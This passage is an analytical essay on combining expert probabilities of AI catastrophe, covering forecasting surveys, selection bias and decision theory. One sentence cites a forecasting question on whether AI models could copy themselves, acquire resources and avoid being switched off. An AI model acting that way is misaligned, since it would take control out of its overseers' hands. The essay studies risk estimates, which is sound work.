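The simplest remedy is to ask experts only for the probability of the conclusion. Each expert can then combine the steps in their own way, and the panel figure for the two experts at 9% would be 9%. But that figure doesn't show how sharply they disagree about each step. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, warn that agreement about a compound event can be "spurious" in this way, and so may deserve less respect than agreement about a basic one.

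One proposal is *premise-based pooling*, in which the group first pools its members' probabilities for the basic events, or premises, and then derives its other probabilities from those. The requirements placed on this pooling usually lead to a weighted average for each premise. This is much more acceptable than the result for yes/no judgments, where similar requirements would force the group to let one member dictate its answers.

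The averages alone don't determine the probability of the conclusion, because two steps at 50% each are compatible with any probability from 0 to 50% for both together. The group needs a view on how the steps are correlated, which it could get by pooling its members' opinions. It also has to agree on which claims are the premises, because, as List and Pettit point out, one person's conclusion may be another's premise. For example, someone who is sure that humanity will survive may infer that one of the steps must fail, without knowing which.

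A panel can avoid these problems by pooling its members' whole probability distributions. For a six-step argument, this takes only six answers from each person, each conditional on the earlier steps. Although six yes/no steps have 64 possible combinations, the chain can end in only seven ways, by breaking at one of the steps or by reaching catastrophe, and the six answers give all seven probabilities. Bates's respondents had therefore already supplied whole distributions, and linear pooling of them gives the 17.3%. So a survey can ask about the steps, which shows why people disagree, as long as analysts multiply each person's answers before averaging across people.

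The exception is a panel of specialists. If the steps are logically independent, premise-based pooling can give an expert more weight on the step they know best, which ordinary linear pooling can't. Suppose that, of the two experts who put the risk of catastrophe at 9%, the first specializes in alignment and the second in safeguards, and each gets a weight of 0.9 on their own subject. The panel's probability is then 82% for each step and, if the steps are also probabilistically independent, 67% for a catastrophe. If their specialties were reversed, the panel's probability would be 18% for each step and 3% for a catastrophe.

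## What surveys and forecasting panels have found

Most of the figures so far came from an invented panel. Researchers have also asked thousands of real people about the risk, and the median answers range from less than 1% to more than 50%. Much of that variation comes from differences in who answered and what event they had in mind, and no pooling rule can correct for either.

### Estimates from 2026

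The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about almost the same event as in the five-expert panel: AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents gave probabilities for different scenarios, including a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

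| Median expert's probability of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These medians don't give an overall probability. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, someone who gave 2% and 10% for the century should put the overall risk at 6% if they thought the scenarios equally likely, or at 4% if they gave the rapid one a one-in-four chance. Doing this for the whole panel would require each member's probability for each scenario, because the 2% and the 10% may come from different people.

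An earlier LEAP question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a given scenario best matched the state of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, but corrected this after readers objected, some of them in comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The answers can't be read as probabilities because someone who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose the rapid scenario answers 25%, and so does someone who sees a one-in-four chance that the whole panel will choose it.

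The ninth wave also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Journalists could therefore use the same survey to report that experts expect an AI disaster or that they think one very unlikely, depending on which question they cited.

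The figures in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* look far more alarming. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years, while the median LEAP expert gave 1% or less to a catastrophe by 2030 in both scenarios. The most likely explanation is that the two groups had different events in mind. The risks in the MIT study include fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy, and it is hard to see how any of these could kill 800 million people.

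Estimates from people who work on preventing such disasters are higher. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

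The question didn't mention AI, so these figures also cover nuclear war and pandemics. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which few or no human values survive. The second respondent would give a lower probability than the first even if both expected the same events.

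### The older benchmarks

In the most cited survey of AI researchers, conducted by AI Impacts in 2023, 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question set no deadline, so the answers should be somewhat higher than the same people would give for the risk by 2100. Academics were still using this survey as their benchmark for expert opinion in November 2026, although AI had changed enormously since it was conducted.

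The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, gave people much longer to think. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade people who disagreed. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the final medians for AI. Catastrophe has the same definition as in LEAP, and extinction means that AI reduces the human population below 5,000.

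| | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (about 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The median is a convenient summary of these forecasts because some of them were zero, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that six superforecasters gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero.

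### Why months of debate brought little agreement

The organisers had hoped the two groups would move closer together. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, gives each group's median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, before and after the discussions. The experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%.

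Whether this counts as convergence depends on how the gap is measured. It halved from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. The narrowing came entirely from the experts, since the superforecasters moved away from the experts' position. Karger thinks news during the tournament could explain the experts' change as well as persuasion could.

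Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of agreement puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others would be about the long run. The first pattern could also come from a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more powerful, since people who believe this will make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and extreme ones for 2100.

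In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants blame the format. They describe running out of energy after months of work, waiting more than a week for replies, and arguing in text threads with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert cited Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster replied that they were only one philosopher's opinion.

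More time and better conversations don't seem to resolve the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views, and each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thinks they came to understand one another's arguments well. The worried group had started at about 25% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics at 0.1%. The institute reports final figures of 20% and 0.12%.

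The 22 participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected the best of these to close only about one percentage point of the gap. One question was whether independent testers would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the testers concluded this, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance that they would.

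The sceptics gave a 90% probability that someone would build very powerful AI by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%, so doubt that it would be built does not explain the sceptics' lower estimates of risk. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts still differed widely when the organisers asked them to assume that someone would develop AGI by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without it. The experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%.

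A longer deadline removed much more of the disagreement. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes were broader than those forecast for 2100, and included the loss of half the population along with a large fall in human wellbeing. But the broader definition alone is unlikely to explain the sceptics' rise from 0.12% to 30%. The two groups seem to disagree much more about how soon AI will become a serious danger than about whether it ever will.

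### How the question shapes the answer

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, which put them between the superforecasters and the experts on both questions. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample examples of probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a lifetime risk of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

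The first of these is 750,000 times lower than the original answer. The organisers had changed two things at once, asking for odds instead of percentages and adding examples. The examples may have mattered more than the format, though people sometimes attribute the drop to the format alone. When the organisers later removed the least likely examples, several respondents chose the least likely one that remained. These respondents probably wanted to say "extremely unlikely" and used the examples to find a number for it.

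Percentages may cause the opposite problem. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and, when asked whether that meant zero, answered "maybe like 15%". Someone used to whole percentages can say 5% or even 15% to mean that something probably won't happen.

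As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the same experiment on superforecasters or experts. Both groups should be harder to sway, because superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and most of the experts already had a view. But the effect on the public was so large that experts could be a thousand times less susceptible and still give answers that differed by a factor of several hundred. Until someone tests this, a median of 3% is more uncertain than the spread of the answers shows.

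When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers for their single biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risks. This result is compatible with the 5% median from 2023.

If all of the more than 4,000 researchers put extinction at 5% but worried most about something more likely, such as misinformation, their median probability would be 5% and none of them would name extinction as their main worry. Members of another group could all put extinction at 0.5% and still name it as their main worry because it would be so much worse than anything else.

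O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to find out whether existential risk is foremost in AI researchers' minds, and the 3% is good evidence that for most it isn't. They conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. That conclusion needs a further argument, because a risk can be few people's main worry and still be large enough to act on.

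### Checking the forecasts that have resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* puts the most and least accurate groups of participants only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

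Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
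| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column contains likelihood ratios. If the four results were independent, we could multiply their ratios, and together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from rapid improvement in language models. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. The right ratio is probably somewhere in between.

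The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology, however. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only about AI. The two groups' similar overall accuracy therefore partly reflects which questions happened to resolve first.

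The experts' better record on AI progress doesn't show that they are right about extinction. Even when the superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%. Someone who corrected the superforecasters' predictions of AI progress but trusted the rest of their reasoning would still end up below the experts' 3%.

The institute also checked whether the people who forecast the near future best were more or less worried about the distant future. The correlation was close to zero for every risk it examined. The more and less worried forecasters may still differ in how well they estimate the risk by 2100, but these questions couldn't be used to determine whose estimates are better. This may be because people who disagreed about the long-run danger often made similar short-run forecasts. Karger had expected this problem, since a flat line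 and the beginning of an exponential curve look much the same. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a median probability of 1%, and the experts 9%.

The results support pooling forecasts on ordinary questions. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But individual forecasters did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, and even the medians did not beat the trend formula. Neither formula helps much in forecasting an event that has never happened.

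For questions about later dates, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts. The top 20% of superforecasters on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top 20% of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. This is only weak evidence for the lower figures, because the top 20% of experts was just five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other.

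### Do 241 language models add evidence?

The 241 language models' answers to the 2023 survey question had a median of 10% and varied far less than the human researchers' answers, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points compared with 23. Assuming there is a true probability, the mean of the models' answers would typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of it if their errors were independent and averaged zero.

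The errors are almost certainly not independent, given how much training text the models share. If any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n models is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two, and a million models would still be worth only two. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth fewer than ten. We can't work out the correlation from how closely the models agree, since an error they all share moves every answer by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

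The models seem to be partly repeating people's judgments. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. If a model's answer comes from the 2023 survey, adding it to the survey's results counts the same researchers twice.

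Some of the variation between models is harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. The more capable models may assess the arguments better, or they may have absorbed more of what worried people write about AI. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, which doesn't support the first explanation. The study suggests testing whether the estimates change when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. For now, the agreement between models is evidence of what text they were trained on and how companies trained them, and it adds very little evidence about the risk itself.

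### Who answers

In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In March 2026, 93% of 89 people at a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agreed with the same statement before the talk began. Opinion may have shifted in two years, but most of the difference is probably because people already worried about AI were more likely to attend.

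The same audience's median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60% before the event and between 60% and 80% afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The survey also required people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised all the estimates.

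Expert panels have similar problems. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually interested in existential risk. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave 10%, even assuming rapid progress. The two groups may have differed from the start, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

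Selection can also lower an estimate. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone is less likely to choose a career building it, so a survey of AI developers may miss some of the most worried people.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academic researchers. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry professionals 3.57. Overall, the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Learning about such ideas may make people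 worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn about them. Either way, a survey with more safety researchers will report a higher risk.

Suppose a fifth of the members of a large profession hold each of the five-expert panel's credences, and some members are three times as likely as the others to answer a survey.

| | Everyone equally likely to answer | Those at 20% and 60% three times as likely | Those at 0.1% and 1% three times as likely |
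|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Mean | 17.2% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Geometric pool | 4.4% | 12.7% | 1.4% |

The median varies by a factor of twenty, more than either of the other two figures, even though no one in the profession has changed their mind. People often choose the median because a few extreme answers can't move it much, but it can still shift a lot when a whole section of the profession is more likely to reply. With a response rate of 10%, like Field's, such differences in who replies could easily go unnoticed.

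Pollsters can correct for an unrepresentative sample when they know how the population is divided, for example by age or sex. Nobody has a list of all AI experts and their credences, and people disagree about who counts as one. The tournament had about three superforecasters for every AI expert, so the median of all participants would have been close to the superforecasters' view, and inviting more AI experts would have raised it. Reporting the groups separately avoids this problem, but anyone who wants one number still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

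## From a combined estimate to a policy choice

Suppose a government could buy a precaution against AI catastrophe, such as a programme of compulsory safety tests. The precaution costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk. If the probability of a catastrophe is p and the loss would be L, measured in the same units as the cost, the precaution lowers the expected loss by p × r × L. It is worth buying if this is more than c, which means

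p > c / (rL).

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. If the precaution costs 1 and removes a fifth of the risk of losing 50, the threshold is 1 / (0.2 × 50) = 10%.

| How the five-expert panel combines its views | Result | Expected saving | Buy the precaution for 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.2% | 1.72 | Yes |
| Median | 5% | 0.50 | No |
| Geometric pool | 4.4% | 0.44 | No |
| Vote on whether the risk is at least 10% | No, 3 to 2 | | No |

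The vote and the median agree because a majority votes yes only when the median reaches the threshold.

The pooling rule matters here only because the threshold is between 4.4% and 17.2%. If the loss were 200, the threshold would be 2.5% and all four methods would favour the precaution. If the precaution cost 2, the threshold would be 20% and all four would reject it. A panel can therefore avoid an argument about pooling by working out the threshold first, although people may disagree about the loss even more than about the probability. Someone who counts the harm to future generations might estimate a loss over a hundred times as large. The threshold would then be below 0.1%, and every expert on the panel would favour the precaution.

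### Is the mean the right probability for decisions?

Some forecasters who otherwise like the geometric mean of the odds prefer the arithmetic mean of the probabilities for decisions. Suppose you can have 10 for certain or take a chance of winning 500. One expert puts that chance at 10% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%, which makes the gamble worth about 5, so the certain 10 is the better choice.

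Now suppose the second expert lowers their estimate to 0.0000001%. The mean hardly changes, but the geometric result falls so far that the gamble is not worth taking even for a prize of 500,000. That seems absurd if you think the first expert has an even chance of being right, because you would then have about a 5% chance of winning.

The mean works in this example because the gamble's value is proportional to the probability of winning. If each expert is equally likely to be right, averaging the gamble's value under each expert's estimate gives the same answer as averaging the probabilities first. For other decisions the order matters. If two experts put the annual chance that an institution will collapse at 10% and 0.1%, they expect it to last 10 years and 1,000 years, an average of 505. The mean probability of 5.05% implies only about 20 years. So the more general method is to work out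 a policy's consequences under each expert's view and then average them. For a precaution like the government's, this amounts to using the mean probability.

People who prefer the most accurate pool reply that the best estimate of a probability can't depend on how you plan to use it. If a catastrophe would be terrible enough to justify caution, L should already reflect how bad it would be, and raising p as well would count the same concern twice. They agree that the gap between the experts is useful to know, because it shows how much the estimate might change with new information. But they think the gambling example favours the mean only because it assumes that one expert is right and the other is wrong, instead of assuming that both have already allowed for being mistaken.

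This reply seems right in principle, but "most accurate" usually means having the best Brier score, which is a poor guide to decisions about rare disasters. Imagine many decisions about whether to buy a precaution that fully prevents a loss of 1, with the costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If you buy whenever the forecast probability is above the cost, your average loss exceeds that of someone who knew the future by exactly half the forecast's Brier score. Only one in a hundred of these precautions is worth buying at a probability below 1%, so mistakes in those decisions barely affect the score.

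There are also theorems on both sides. The two experts who each put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, one almost entirely from loss of control and the other almost entirely from misuse, would both take a precaution that guarded against either kind of catastrophe and was worth taking at any risk above 30%. But if the group pools their probabilities for the two causes geometrically, its total is 22%, so it rejects the precaution. Elkin and Pettigrew present a 1995 theorem by Philippe Mongin that any rule other than linear pooling, which takes a weighted average, will sometimes reverse a preference that all the members share, even when they have the same values. The theorem doesn't help the five-expert panel choose between its mean and its median, because both count as weighted averages on a single yes/no question.

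Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, reaches a different conclusion by requiring a group to behave like a single rational person, with preferences that follow expected utility and change by Bayesian updating when evidence arrives. Adding a minimal requirement to respect unanimity and a technical condition, Dietrich proves that the group must combine its members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically. So deciding by expected value does not by itself justify using the arithmetic mean. The choice also depends on whether the group cares more about never overruling its members when they agree or about updating like a single Bayesian.

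### How much would the policy change the risk?

The case for spending on a precaution depends on how much it would reduce the risk, so a 60% risk justifies no such spending if nobody can reduce it, and a 1% risk might justify a great deal if a cheap test would eliminate it. The government in the example needs to know whether the precaution would lower the probability of catastrophe by more than c/L, which is two percentage points. If the risk is 17.2%, removing a fifth of it lowers the probability by 3.4 points, which is enough to justify the precaution.

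This calculation sometimes doesn't require an estimate of the overall risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety although he was unsure how worried to be. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 5%, the expected number is about 400,000.

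Experts may disagree about r as well as p. Suppose the expert at 60% is so worried because they think almost nothing will work, and expects the precaution to remove only 5% of the risk, while the other four still expect it to remove 20%. The average reduction in probability is 1.6 percentage points, and the precaution is no longer worth taking, even though the panel's mean probability of catastrophe is still 17.2%. Anyone running a survey to inform a policy should therefore ask each respondent for the probability of catastrophe with and without the policy, then average the differences.

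LEAP comes closer to this than most surveys. Its median expert estimates are 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute describes such questions as a way to "partially identify the additional risk" from rapid progress. The identification is only partial because worlds with slow and rapid progress may also differ in other ways.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of an international race to build AI. If there is a race, progress is rapid 90% of the time and the risk of catastrophe is 11%, whatever the speed. If there isn't, progress is rapid 10% of the time and the risk is 1%, again whatever the speed. Someone who believed all this would give a 10% chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, the same as the LEAP medians. But they would think that slowing AI down without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

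Even if speed caused the whole difference, a policy would rarely be certain to move the world from one scenario to the other. If there were only two scenarios and a tax on computing power lowered the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 40%, the tax would reduce the risk by a tenth of eight percentage points. That reduction of 0.8 points is well short of the two points the government needs.

P(A|B) is the probability of A given that we observe B, and P(A|do(B)) is the probability of A if we bring B about. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* uses this distinction to criticize *futarchy*, a proposal to choose policies by betting on what will happen if a government adopts them. People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but trials suggest that taking vitamin D helps very little. People with high levels also tend to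 be richer, thinner and healthier in other ways.

With AI, the bias could make a good policy look harmful. A government would be more likely to halt AI development if it had seen something frightening in secret tests. Forecasters who know this should give a higher probability of catastrophe on learning that the government will halt development, even if they think halting reduces the risk. Letting the forecasts decide the policy doesn't remove the problem. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that markets would still favour policies that are signs of a healthy society over policies that cause one. In comments on Dynomight's post, a defender of futarchy replied that the market will converge on whichever conditional estimate wins the most bets, and that this is the one to use. But an estimate can win bets by predicting which governments will be in trouble, without showing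 which policies would help them.

The economist Abaluck (2026) faces this difficulty in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, which proposes regulating AI companies based on forecasts. AI models with access to the companies' code and training runs would forecast the probability of specified disasters if current research continued. If the probability rose too high, regulators would pause development until the forecast risk from resuming had fallen. Abaluck admits that forecasts of how each regulation would change the risk would be more relevant to decisions. But these would depend heavily on the regulation's details, and he thinks the simpler forecasts are better evidence that *some* action is needed, though they can't identify which.

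For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% assuming AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and similar materials to screen their customers and orders.

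If we take these medians at face value, the safeguards remove about two thirds of the risk in that scenario, or 0.85 percentage points a year. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, this would save an expected 850 lives a year, which a government can compare with the cost of screening. A government can also use these figures without knowing when AI will become this capable, which the experts were bad at predicting. Most of them thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems until after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025. The main weakness, as with LEAP, is that the difference between two medians may not equal the reduction a typical expert expects.

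### When a group overrules its own members

So far everyone has agreed about the size of the loss. Suppose instead that two people disagree about it, and are considering a precaution that costs 1 and would remove the whole risk. The first thinks a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100, for an expected loss of 0.5. The second thinks it has a 40% chance but would cause a loss of only 2, for an expected loss of 0.8. Neither would pay 1 for the precaution.

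Their mean credence is 20.25% and their mean loss is 51, so a group that averages credences and losses separately has an expected loss of 10.3. It would buy the precaution at up to ten times the price that both members refused.

Other ways of pooling don't avoid the problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) consider groups that form their probabilities only from the members' probabilities and their values only from the members' values. They require the group to adopt any probabilities that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member prefers another. They prove that the group's probabilities must then always be those of one particular member.

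Mongin's 1995 theorem extends this, and *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) states it informally. The theorem assumes that a group and its members all maximize expected utility, and that the group must share any preference its members share. If the members differ enough in both beliefs and values, the group must copy either one member's probabilities or one member's values. Under a stronger version of the requirement, which also covers cases where some members are indifferent, no group preference is possible. Allowing people to have ranges of probabilities doesn't help much. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves a similar impossibility even when everyone has the same range.

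The two people could avoid contradicting themselves by averaging their expected losses, 0.5 and 0.8, which gives 0.65, so the group still refuses the precaution. But then the group has no probability to use in other decisions, and its choice depends on how we ask the question. It refuses the precaution if we ask each person only what the precaution is worth to them, but buys it if we ask about the probability and the loss separately. Elkin and Pettigrew cite Matthias Hild's result that a group's preference can switch back and forth many times as we describe a decision in more detail.

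### Should a unanimous choice stand?

One response is that the group need not follow its members in such cases. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each would gain 1 by winning, lose 5 by dying and gain nothing if they called it off. Fighting makes sense for each man only if he is more than 83% sure of winning, so if both want to fight, at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances. Gilboa and his co-authors call this *spurious unanimity*, a term Mongin had used in his 2015 paper, which he wrote in 1997. The two men's disagreements about facts and about values have cancelled out, so their agreement gives society no reason to endorse the duel.

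Gilboa and colleagues therefore require society to follow its members only when they agree about the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that society's probabilities must then be a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, and its values a weighted sum of their values. Averaging both, which gave the 10.3, meets this requirement. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had earlier taken a similar view of panels of experts. He thought an option that came out best on the experts' average probabilities and average values was a better choice than one every expert preferred.

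The opposing view is that a unanimous choice should stand, whatever people's reasons for it. If the two people are the only ones who would pay for the precaution or suffer the catastrophe, it is hard to see what authority anyone has to make them buy it. Mongin rejects the general principle that unanimous preferences are binding but treats political decisions separately. In a democracy, laws are legitimate because they come from the people, and Mongin doubts that spurious unanimity is enough to call this legitimacy into question. He also points out that if people's reasons conflict, an outsider has no basis for adopting either their shared preference or its opposite, so finding that their unanimous rejection of a precaution is spurious is not an argument for taking it.

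Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, later proposed a way to tell the two kinds of case apart. They argue that tastes can't be mistaken but beliefs can, so a unanimous preference should count only if some single set of beliefs would justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test because the two men can't both have more than an 83% chance of winning. The unanimous rejection of the precaution passes because, at any credence below 1%, the person who fears a loss of 100 and the person who fears a loss of 2 would both reject it.

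This makes the case for overruling them weaker than the case for stopping the duel. But the test is lenient, since a credence below 1% is enough for the refusal to pass, even though one of the two people has a credence of 40%. If they discussed the evidence and agreed on a credence between 1% and 50%, the first person would want the precaution and the second still wouldn't.

Agreement about probabilities can be misleading too. Mongin imagines an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both draw white. Each assumes that the other probably drew black, so both think the total number of white balls drawn is unlikely to be even. Someone who heard both opinions could work out that both balls were white, which makes the total even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) uses this kind of case, called "complementary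 ignorance", to argue against the rule that society should follow people whenever they agree on the probabilities. Such cases are a reason for experts to exchange evidence before anyone combines their opinions.

### Voting on the policy itself

The simplest way to make the decision is to let people vote on the precaution. Voters each weigh the risk, the potential loss and the precaution's cost in their own way, so they don't have to agree on a probability. This suits the view that people are entitled to choose their own precautions.

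But the result of a vote may depend on factual disagreements that the voters would not want it to depend on. If a third voter, with a credence of 5% and an expected loss of 2.5, joins the two who refused the precaution, the precaution loses two to one. If scientists then persuade all three that the risk is 5%, the first voter, who fears a loss of 100, changes sides, and the precaution wins two to one. No one's values have changed, and neither has the third voter's credence. Mongin calls such results "spurious majority" and thinks they are familiar in the history of Western democracies.

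Telling voters what the experts think before they vote would help with this. But if voters are supposed to rely on experts for the facts, perhaps the experts should supply the probability and the public should decide only how much risk is too much.

### Experts estimate, the public sets the limit

According to *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a report by the think tank CFG, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in other industries, including nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely.

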